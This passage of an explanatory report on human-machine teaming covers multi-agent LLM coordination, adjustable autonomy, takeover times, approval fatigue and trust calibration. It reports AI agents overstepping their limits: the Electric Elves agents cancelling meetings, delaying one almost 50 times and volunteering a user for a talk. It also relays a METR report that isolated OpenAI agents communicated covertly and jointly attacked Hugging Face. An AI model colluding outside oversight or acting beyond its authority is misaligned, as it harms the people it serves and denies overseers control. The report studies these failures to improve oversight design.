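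Adding one instruction for each stage to the prompt recovered about 38 per cent of the tax (±14 percentage points). The researchers then left out one instruction at a time. The prompt recovered only 10 per cent of the tax without the instruction to re-derive the answer, but still recovered 36 per cent without the instruction to integrate. This is surprising because missing integration had been the best predictor of a high tax in the original conversations. An engineer who relied on the transcripts alone would have started with the wrong instruction. The most useful instruction also depended on the type of puzzle. It was re-derivation for spatial puzzles, grounding for questions about relations, and querying for constraints.

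### Will better models remove the problem?

The best evidence that future models will coordinate well is that the tax falls as models become more capable. If the strongest models already coordinate well on some puzzles, the next ones may do so on most. But Sun and colleagues' chart orders the models by their averages in the same experiment, not by an outside measure of ability, so it is weaker evidence of a steady trend than it looks. The experiment also tested only pairs of agents on artificial puzzles.

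In the two studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strong models on the puzzles but lost about half of their solo success on CooperBench. A likely reason is that half a maze fits into one message and doesn't change afterwards, while a programmer's work changes with every edit, so the first message about it is soon out of date. A river search is more like the programming, since the drones move, the water rises and people turn up at farmhouses. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on CooperBench. But they will probably also do better alone, so a higher score for pairs would not by itself show that the gap between solo and paired work had closed. Ishfaq and Melo also cite an experiment in which capable models cooperated poorly even though helping had no downside for them.

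Teams may also contain models of different strength. When Sun and colleagues paired GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, the pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on their order. Without the other model, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. Upgrading one member therefore helps a lot, but the team still scores below its stronger member.

Cemri and colleagues argue instead that developers need to improve the design of the system and can't just wait for better models. Ishfaq and Melo offer some support for this, citing a result that designs with a feedback loop neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made simple one-way pipelines collapse. The prompt change in the collaboration tax study is a small design change of this kind. But Khatua and colleagues also tried changing the prompts, and it made only a marginal difference on CooperBench.

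The most direct test of team structure goes partly against the design view. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in which several agents debated the answer to a question or a programming problem. They compared teams that differed in only one respect, on the same questions:

| Change to the team | Effect on the rate of failure |
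|---|---|
| Letting agents look up evidence | Fell from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions |
| Seven agents instead of three | No significant change |
| A hierarchy | No significant change, though answers switched back and forth less |
| Explicit roles | No detectable effect |

Pitre and colleagues then examined the 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round. In nearly 95 per cent of them, the agents failed to recover from an error, which is almost true by definition because the final answer was wrong. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 per cent, but successful teams corrected more of their mistakes. Agents settled on an answer too early in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful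 ones.

Majorities were hard to persuade. In about 61 per cent of the debates, the majority began with a wrong answer, and only a third of those groups ended with the right one. When a minority was right, the group rejected its answer more than twice as often as it accepted it. Agreement among three drones that nobody is on the island should therefore give the operator little reassurance if two of them changed their reports after hearing from the third.

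These agents were open-weight models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters, many of them small, and they debated answers rather than dividing up work. Stronger models might make better use of roles and a hierarchy. But the result fits the forecasting experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, where no architecture was significantly better than another but they failed in different ways. In one case, agents criticised one another's forecasts and persuaded a correct minority to change its view. In another, agents working in sequence passed on thin evidence until a later one turned it into a confident forecast. Changing a team's structure may mostly change which errors it makes.

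Engineers should therefore not wait for better models, but nor should they expect much from giving agents job titles and a manager. The best-supported changes give agents evidence they would otherwise lack, or make them check a result independently before they accept it. Checking by a central orchestrator counts as independent if the orchestrator examines the work and not just the report. For the river team, a program should also compare the drones' planned routes before take-off. If the drones have to agree on whether a warm spot is a person, each should record its own judgement before it sees the others'.

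Agents can also coordinate when they are not supposed to. According to a report by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation communicated with one another during a test in July 2026 and jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A team's specification therefore has to state which agents must communicate and which must not.

The most common failure in CooperBench is also the hardest to engineer away, because the agent already had the information it needed. A better protocol would only have delivered the same message more reliably. Merging the code earlier would have exposed the conflict sooner, but only after at least one agent had done work that didn't fit. Mistakes can't always be fixed afterwards, since a drone can't go back and search a strip at the moment when the swimmer was there. Engineers still lack an established way to make an agent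 change its plan when a teammate announces a change, or to find out before the team starts whether it will.

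## Dividing authority between people and machines

If drone 3 doesn't act on the message that drone 2 has left its strip, the operator can redirect drone 3. That works only if she notices in time and her command overrides the drone's plan. Engineers therefore have to decide, for each kind of action, who may start it, who may stop it, and what happens when the person who should decide doesn't answer.

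### Approval, veto and delegation

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues compare ways for a person and a drone to share the decision to deliver a flotation device. With a "human in the loop", the drone waits for a person to dispatch it and asks for input on specific tasks. With a "human on the loop", the drone may start the delivery itself while a person supervises and can cancel it. The researchers prefer a joint decision, in which the person and the drone weigh the options using a shared picture of the mission.

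Another option is delegation within limits, where a person sets the limits beforehand and the machine makes its own decisions within them. For example, the commander could let any drone leave its strip for up to two minutes to look at a warm spot.

These arrangements differ most in what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy with another screen for 20 seconds, a drone that needs approval waits, while one that the operator can veto goes ahead. Approval therefore suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait. A veto is useful only if a person has time to notice, understand and cancel the plan. Delegation suits frequent, minor decisions and places where the machine can't contact anyone.

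Two of the case studies described by Farrell and colleagues give the machine very different amounts of authority. DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments, suggests diagnoses, investigations and treatments, but leaves the final judgement to a clinician. A drone that inspects underground mines may lose its signal, so its engineers worked on letting it retrace its path and land without help. The river team's rule for the flotation device combines these approaches by requiring the operator to approve each drop and the drone to refuse if a boat is too close.

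### Why one setting rarely lasts a whole mission

Designers often describe the division of authority using levels that run from manual to fully automatic. A task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop debating such levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force's main reason, which is that a mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, and each can be divided differently between person and computer. For example, no single level describes drone 2 when it is holding its altitude by itself, proposing a new route, and waiting for permission to drop a flotation device.

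Bradshaw and colleagues replace the scale with two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can cope alone, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. A machine with more freedom than competence is over-trusted. The opposite error is under-reliance. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers managed closely because a failure would have been costly. A drone's competence drops when it flies into fog, so its freedom should drop too. Levels can still give a regulator or a buyer a rough description of a product, but they don't help a designer decide what the drone should do when it reaches the fog.

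Adjustable autonomy means that a machine's authority changes during the work, usually because it hands a decision to a person or takes one back. A transfer of control between team members is called a handover. In a mixed-initiative system, either side can start the change. The operator can pull drone 2 off its route, and drone 2 can send her an image to judge. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that a handover does more than move a task. If the drone starts judging images itself, for instance, the operator gains the job of noticing when it judges badly.

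### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used a system of software agents, called the Electric Elves, to manage part of its office life. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. The agents worked together using Tambe's STEAM rules. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first design failed.

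Friday learned from its user's past answers. One set of learned rules determined what to do, and another determined whether to ask first. If the rules told it to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Several expensive mistakes followed:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
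- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit stopped the agent from waiting too long but forced it to act when it was least able to judge. Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than choose once between asking and acting. They write H for giving the decision to a human, A for the agent deciding, and D for changing the team's plan to gain time. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then act", and HDA means "ask, gain time, then act". A strategy can also include several people. The river team follows such a strategy when a question about a warm spot goes unanswered.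 After 30 seconds the question goes to the commander, and the drone is never given the decision.

### When to stop waiting

Comparing strategies requires estimates of how good each member's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, and how much is lost by waiting or by changing the plan. Suppose drone 2 sees a warm spot drifting downstream and has to choose between following it and finishing its strip. The drone chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent, and a correct choice is worth 100 points. The operator's reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds, so if she hasn't replied yet, the chance that she replies in the next second is about 1 in 20. After *t* seconds, waiting loses 0.05*t* points per second because the spot is drifting away.

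The drone's own choice is worth 80 points on average and the operator's 95. Waiting a little longer therefore gains

> 0.05 × (95 − 80) = 0.75 points per second

The loss from waiting reaches the same rate when 0.05*t* = 0.75, or *t* = 15. The drone should ask, wait up to 15 seconds, and decide alone if no reply has arrived. The probability of a reply within that time is 1 − e^(−15/20) ≈ 0.53.

| Strategy | Expected value |
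|---|---|
| Act at once | 80.0 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 75.0 |
| Ask, then act after 15 seconds | 84.4 |

Asking the better judge and waiting is the worst choice here, even though she always answers eventually. Waiting loses 20 points on average, and her better judgement adds only 15.

The result depends on the drone losing points faster the longer it waits. If it lost a constant 0.5 points per second, another second would always be worth it and the drone should wait indefinitely. At a constant 1 point per second, it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the losses from waiting do not accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with whoever received it.

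The drone should wait less time for a slower operator, though a designer might be tempted to make it wait longer out of politeness. If the operator's mean reply time were 60 seconds, waiting would gain only 0.25 points per second, and the drone should stop waiting after 5 seconds.

The drone may also be able to gain more time for a reply. Suppose the coordinating program can have drone 3 finish the strip and have a boat light the bank to slow the warm spot's drift out of view. The penalty for waiting would then start again from zero. After 15 seconds without a reply, drone 2 would be back where it began, with an expected value of 84.4 points instead of 80. Postponing once is worthwhile if it loses the team less than 4.4 points.

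These sums assume that the drone's estimate of its own accuracy is correct, that a quick answer from the operator is as good as a slow one, and that 15 seconds of silence reveals nothing about her. If silence is a sign that she has left her desk, the drone should act sooner.

### What the redesign changed

Scerri and colleagues rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, which lets a program compare actions by looking several steps ahead at how likely and how harmful their possible outcomes are. The model for each meeting had 2,800 possible states. It penalized keeping people waiting, interrupting the user, moving the meeting and making the wrong decision. The penalty grew with each further delay of the same meeting, and a fourth delay was forbidden. Friday now favored one long delay over many short ones, and it asked the user before a risky cancellation.

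The best strategy varied with the situation. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld computer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers calculated a value of 41.9 for asking and then acting, 14.8 for acting at once, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher value than acting at once.

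Users could also set rules that overrode the calculation. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and one rule stopped Friday from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting. Such rules help when the user knows something the designer's estimates leave out.

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. None of the four kinds of mistake came back. This is a before-and-after comparison by people who were testing their own system, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also leaves out that users felt they had less privacy and that some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late. *Electric Elves*, a retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and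 colleagues (2008), lists privacy and social norms among the project's lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

Choosing a presenter did not require the elaborate model. Conditions hardly varied from week to week, so the researchers could replace the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then acted. In tests on logged auctions, the two methods gave very similar closing times. A fixed rule is fine where costs and reply times are stable, but they are not stable in a flood.

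### A control loop with a person in it

A strategy needs current information about the person as well as the machine. Engineers often organise self-adapting systems as a MAPE-K loop, which doesn't require a person. The loop is named after its parts: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, all drawing on shared knowledge. When drone 2 enters fog, it measures the visibility (monitor), works out that its camera will miss people (analyse), chooses a lower altitude (plan) and descends (execute). The shared knowledge includes the drone's map, goals and safety limits.

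Cleland-Huang and colleagues add people at every stage:

- Monitor: the system also records what the operator has ordered, how busy she is, and how fast she responds.
- Analyse: she gets live views and a history of past decisions, because a still picture is out of date within seconds.
- Plan: she can change goals or take over a task, and the system may reduce its alerts if her responses slow down.
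- Execute: people and drones both act, sometimes together and sometimes apart.
- Knowledge: the system keeps models of what each drone is doing, which alerts matter most, and what a person can usefully do at the moment. A button for viewing live video, for instance, disappears when a drone has switched off its camera to save power.

Their DroneResponse system uses the loop to determine when a drone needs human help. The vision software gives each sighting a confidence score, the probability that it has classified the object correctly, and a reliability score, which accounts for noisy images and conditions unlike those in its training data. If reliability is low, the drone alerts the operator, who watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If she does not respond in time, the system logs this and responsibility returns to the drone.

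In the notation of Scerri and colleagues this is HA, and it has the weakness seen in the Elves. If nobody answers, the drone is left with the same unreliable judgement that made it ask. The published procedure leaves open how long the drone should wait and what it may do afterwards, so a designer still has to specify how harmful a delay or a wrong action would be.

People and machines can also undo each other's decisions. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone that flies close to a river to get better images. Reflections from the water interfere with its sensors and trigger an emergency landing. The operator orders it to climb, the drone resumes its own plan, and the cycle repeats. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, automation repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The machine tends to prevail in such conflicts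 because it reacts faster. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest a simple remedy for the drone, in which the system detects the cycle and restricts the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. This stops the cycle, but it gives the operator full control of an aircraft in trouble.

*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) treats the deadline as a requirement instead of weighing it against other objectives. A rescue robot finds someone who has fallen and chooses between asking a nearby survivor to help and calling a professional. It estimates how likely the survivor is to agree. It then considers only strategies with at least a required probability of getting help to the person within a time limit, and looks for the one that best meets its other objectives. The guarantee depends on how accurately the robot predicts human behaviour, however, and in early simulations evacuation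 times were not significantly different from those of a robot that always called the professionals.

### How long a takeover takes

Automated driving provides the most measurements of handovers to people. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers in a simulator resume control in non-urgent situations, sometimes while monitoring the car and sometimes while reading a newspaper. Drivers responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. According to Solar Daily, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers have to accommodate this whole range, not only the mean or median.

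*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, supports him. In one collection of 520 results, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. People generally respond faster in urgent situations, which helps explain why Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took so long. Takeover times are also typically skewed, with a minority of people needing far more time than average. Likewise, in the drone example, a designer who allowed the operator her mean of 20 seconds would miss 37 per cent of her replies.

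Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues cite findings that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that time, and that it may be too short for most of them in real traffic. Asking very early has drawbacks too, because drivers may take the request for a false alarm. The review therefore proposes a budget that varies:

> time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

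In the review, a takeover is complete at the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake, although a person can brake without knowing what is ahead. In the studies that recommended a time budget, the takeover averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer after it averaged 6 seconds. Drivers therefore need more time after the moment that researchers usually measure than before it.

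Someone who has only been monitoring a machine is poorly prepared to take over from it. Long passive monitoring is tiring and lowers alertness. The monitor has not been making the small decisions that keep a driver or pilot informed, so she first has to work out what the machine was doing and why it stopped. Machines also tend to hand over when conditions have exceeded their limits, which leaves her with the hardest part of the job. The pilots who took over late from automation that had been compensating for ice were in this position, as was the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash.

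In a 2017 Breaking Defense article, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says of an inattentive supervisor, "You have the illusion of human judgment." The article applies the phrase to the US Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003. Eriksson and Stanton's result suggests that supervisors do better when they watch the system than when they read a newspaper, but a short simulator session demands less sustained attention than a night of watching three drones that find nothing.

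### Permissions and approval fatigue

LLM agents in offices and software teams raise the same questions, but over many more decisions. Engineers usually sort an agent's possible actions into those it may take freely, those that need approval and those it may never take. For example, an agent might be free to read the mission log, need approval to email a family, and have no access to the delete command. A program outside the language model should enforce these limits, because the model may misread or fail to follow instructions in its prompt.

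Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after approving many harmless ones. Suppose an operator must approve or reject 120 actions proposed by the coordinating program in one night, and two of them are bad. Reading each request properly takes 15 seconds, so reading all of them takes half an hour. If she presses "yes" every time, she saves most of that half hour and is right 118 times out of 120. The log will contain 120 human approvals, which may appear to satisfy a legal duty of human oversight.

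Now suppose that limits set in advance cover 110 of the harmless actions. The operator then sees ten requests, two of them bad, and has the time and a reason to read them. This helps only if the limits don't also let the bad actions through. Explaining every request is a less certain remedy because *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* warns that explanations may only make people rely on the machine more.

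An approval step can also have no reviewer, as with the automatic approval of plans in Claude Code's agent teams. The permission rules are the safeguard there, but a reader who sees only the word "approved" could assume that the lead, or a person, had read the plan.

Limits on single actions miss harm that accumulates. Most permission lists would probably have allowed each of Team Agent's 16 tags of the vice-president, because a single tag looks harmless. The Friday agent that moved a meeting almost 50 times made the same kind of mistake 25 years earlier. Its redesign suggests counting repetitions and making each one harder to justify. For example, an agent could tag someone twice on its own but need approval for a third tag.

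Engineers can test whether human approval is still an effective check by recording how long people spend on each request and occasionally inserting a harmless one that a careful reader would refuse. If the operator approves it in one second, the check isn't working, and sending fewer requests will probably help more than a reminder to pay attention.

### When there is no time to understand

Some handovers leave too little time for any of this. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who found that drivers in some situations could hardly ever regain stable control, and who therefore recommend that the car stop by itself without asking the driver to take over. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allows 30 seconds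 for a driver who may have been asleep to take over, and then stops.

Stopping works when the drone can do it safely. Drone 2 can hover only while its battery lasts, and landing where it is could put it in the river or on a boat. Its requests may also come when the other two drones need help, since the fog that confuses one soon reaches the others. If the operator answers questions one at a time and takes 20 seconds for each, the last drone waits a minute on average.

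The commander can decide in advance how to handle emergencies that the team can foresee, for example that a failing drone should ditch in the water rather than come down near people. Unforeseen emergencies are harder, such as when a drone is outside the conditions it was designed for, has no safe way to stop, and has three seconds left. The operator, who has the authority to decide, can't understand the situation in time, and the drone can act in time but has no sound basis for choosing. Engineers have no established method for deciding whether the operator or the drone should have control in such a case.

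## Human reliance on machine teammates and team performance

Even when the operator has time to decide, she has to judge whether the drone is right. Suppose drone 2 reports that nobody is at a bend in the river, but she thinks she sees an arm in the thermal image. If she always defers to the drone or always overrules it, the team judges no better than one of them would alone. Having both judgements helps only if she can tell which to follow, and experiments show that people are often bad at this.

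### Misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two mistakes people make in deciding whether to rely on a machine. Misuse means relying on it when the assumptions behind its design don't hold. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when they didn't intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting a machine that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. One form of misuse is automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when available evidence contradicts it.

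Calibrated reliance avoids both errors. It depends partly on how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do, and Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this match:

- Calibration: the level of trust corresponds to the machine's capability. Too much is overtrust and too little is distrust.
- Resolution: trust changes when capability changes. An operator who trusts a drone almost as much in fog as in clear air has poor resolution.
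- Specificity: trust attaches to a particular function or situation. The operator may trust a drone to hold its altitude but not to recognise a child.

An operator's trust in a drone can be well calibrated on average, and she can still rely on it at the wrong moments. If the drone is right on 90 per cent of images and she trusts it to that extent on every image, her trust matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help her identify the 10 per cent it gets wrong.

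### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) reviews all three. A common questionnaire on trust in robots has 14 items. People interpret its words and picture robots differently, so the same score from two operators can mean different things. Behavioural measures include how often people use the robot, how often they intervene and how fast they decide. Physiological measures include brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements.

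Trust questionnaires and reliance logs often disagree because they measure different things, so both can be accurate. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, which other factors also affect. An operator who distrusts a drone may still accept its reports because she has three screens to watch. Another may trust the drone but fly it by hand because she is confident in her own flying, or because switching on the automation takes more effort than it saves.

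Physiological signals are even harder to interpret. Webb and Hunt cite work suggesting that people who trust a machine more show a smaller rise in heart rate when it has an accident. But they also propose using heart rate to estimate how dangerous the surroundings are, so a fast pulse during a flood could indicate either low trust or danger. Eye movements are also ambiguous, since a long gaze can mean that a person feels secure or is checking the robot after a mistake.

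Engineers can check whether reliance is calibrated by comparing the operator's decisions with the correct answers. If she accepts 95 per cent of the drone's correct reports and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, she is barely telling them apart, regardless of how much trust she reports on a questionnaire. Engineers can make this comparison in an exercise, where they know where volunteers are hidden along the bank, but in a real search nobody may ever learn which reports were wrong.

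### How good the person's choices have to be

Suppose the drone and the operator each judge whether an image shows a person. The drone is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 images, on average:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drone right | 72 | 18 |
| Drone wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree about 18 + 8 = 26 images. If the operator settles these by tossing a coin, she gets 13 right, and the pair scores 72 + 13 = 85 per cent, which is worse than the drone alone. If she settles a share *s* of the disagreements correctly, the pair beats the drone only when

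> 0.72 + 0.26*s* > 0.90, so *s* > 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69

The drone is right in 69 per cent of the disagreements, so she would match that rate by always accepting its answer. To do better, she has to catch some of the drone's errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers. If she always chose correctly, the pair would score 98 per cent.

People who report that a mixed team "performs better" may mean any of three comparisons. This is how they come out for the pair that tosses a coin:

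| The pair compared with | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +5 points | Does the machine help the person? |
| The machine alone | −5 points | Does the person help the machine? |
| The better of the two | −5 points | Is the pair better than its best member? |

The last two comparisons agree here only because the drone is better than the operator. If she were better, the pair could beat the drone and still do worse than she would alone. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the pair beats the operator alone, even if she was making the drone's results worse. Comparing the pair with the operator alone is still relevant when law or ethics requires a person to decide, because the machine can't then be used by itself.

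The assumption of independent errors matters too, because a second judge is most useful when it fails on different images from the first. Suppose the drone and the operator both tend to miss people under branches, so that both are wrong about 8 images instead of 2. They then disagree about only 14, and the drone is right about 12 of those. The operator has to settle more than 86 per cent of these disagreements correctly to improve on the drone, and even perfect choices would raise the pair's accuracy only to 92 per cent.

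### The baseline from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

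On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). However, these combinations did worse than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-machine combinations performed worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they performed better (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, because only 34 of the 370 results concerned them.

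Relative ability mattered even more. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both members (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks illustrates this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
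| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the system's, and people kept every answer on which they and the system agreed, then they settled about 60 per cent of the disagreements correctly. They would have needed to settle about 69 per cent correctly to match the system's accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the machine. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, and someone who tends to keep their own answer loses little if that answer is usually the better one. Under both explanations, a stronger machine makes it harder for the person to add anything. The systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and on many decision tasks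 a newer one would probably outperform the person.

The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular team. Researchers may also have chosen tasks that suit laboratories more than workplaces. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the machine separate subtasks from the start, as when a drone scans and its operator judges. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from statistically significant.

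### Confidence, explanations and training

A display of the drone's confidence could, in principle, show the operator when to rely on the drone. Suppose the drone marks 20 per cent of its images as doubtful. It is correct on 60 per cent of those and 97.5 per cent of the rest, or 90 per cent overall. If the operator is correct 80 per cent of the time on both kinds, she can decide the doubtful images herself and leave the rest to the drone. The pair then scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 97.5 = 94 per cent. This works because the drone is less confident about the images it is more likely to get wrong. A display that showed "90 per cent" on every image would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the operator choose which images to decide herself.

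Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well human-AI teams performed. The confidence values may have been uninformative, or people may have ignored them. This finding comes from comparing different experiments, so a well-designed display could still help a particular team.

Explanations made no significant difference either, and operators may find a fluent explanation of a wrong answer especially hard to resist. An explanation is more likely to help if the operator can check it quickly. If the drone outlines the shape it mistook for an arm, she can see at once that it is a branch. An explanation such as "heat pattern consistent with a person" only repeats the drone's claim that it found a person.

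Training is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Webb and Hunt recommend teaching people before a mission how a robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. They cite an experiment in which telling people different things about a chatbot changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. A briefing can therefore change trust without any change in the machine, and one that oversells the machine would encourage misuse. Practice on images with known answers seems safer, because an operator can see for herself, for example, that a drone misses people under branches. How long before a mission such training works best is still unknown.

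### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

After a robot makes a mistake, it can apologise, explain, deny the fault or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt report that, in a review of trust repair, apologies worked better soon after the mistake than later, explanations helped less when the mistake was serious, and promises had no consistent effect of their own. No method has proved better than the others. Watching a robot complete tasks successfully also increases trust over time and, unlike an apology, gives people evidence about the robot. An apology may restore trust in a drone that is still unreliable because its camera is dirty.

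Webb and Hunt argue that repair is only part of the problem. Trust can decline without an obvious mistake, and a task can suddenly require more trust than the previous one did. They propose "satisficing" trust instead, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand:

1. Before the mission, the team measures its trust in the robots, learns how they work, and agrees when they should have more or less autonomy.
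2. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as manual overrides and the distance people keep from a robot. Each robot has one model of how much the others trust it and another of how much it should trust them.
3. If trust is too low for the next task, the robot tries to raise it, or a person takes more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, the robot warns of its limits.
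4. After the mission, the team uses the logs to simulate what other actions would have achieved.

Giving a person more control is probably the most useful of these measures, because it doesn't require persuading anyone to trust the machine. If the commander doesn't trust drone 2 to aim a flotation device, the operator can aim it while the drone holds its position.

Nobody has tested the framework as a whole, and Webb and Hunt call it an outline. They have tested one possible signal of trust in an experiment with 22 participants, who each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in a participant's trust correlated with how closely her movements were synchronised with those of the robot she used most. After the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The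 correlation doesn't show whether trust causes the synchrony or results from it. Synchrony would also be of little use as a signal for an operator who controls drones from a desk.

The framework also sets its target for trust by what the task requires, whereas calibrated reliance requires trust to match what the machine can do. If a task needs more trust than drone 2 deserves, raising the operator's trust to that level would lead to misuse. Warnings and a change of control are then the right responses, but the software can choose them only if it has good estimates of both the drone's reliability and the operator's trust.

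### A day at Procter & Gamble

Experiments with generative AI have since added evidence on creation tasks, where the meta-analysis had little. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For one day in 2024, each worked on a real product problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know the conditions then rated the solutions. The table shows the average quality in standard deviations, compared with people who worked alone without AI:

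| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by 0.15, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), and adding a second person to someone who had AI barely changed average quality. However, about 15 per cent of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone without AI.

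These comparisons are all with people who had no AI, or between groups that had it. The experiment did not test the AI tool alone, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on what the tool would have produced. This matters because many participants kept more than three quarters of the tool's sentences in their final text. The groups with AI also received an hour of training in using it, so the gains can't be attributed to the tool alone. Their solutions were more than twice as long as those of individuals working without AI, and the length may have impressed the raters.

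The experiment also suggests that people using AI were worse at choosing their best idea. Everyone first wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs who used AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Those using AI still ended up with better ideas because their whole set was better. Choosing among ideas is a decision task, so this fits the meta-analysis, where combinations of humans and AI did worse at decision tasks than at creation tasks.

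### Advertisements made with an agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent based on GPT-4o that could edit shared work by itself, whereas the Procter & Gamble tool only answered prompts. They randomly paired 2,234 participants with either another person or the agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or the agent, but nearly 95 per cent of those paired with the agent guessed correctly.

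In the October 2026 version, people who worked with the agent produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people who worked in human pairs. Because a pair has two workers, each human-agent team still produced about 25 per cent fewer advertisements than each human pair. Which figure matters depends on whether the employer is short of staff or of time. Raters preferred the text from the human-agent teams and the images from the human pairs. The human-agent teams' texts were also more alike than the human pairs' texts.

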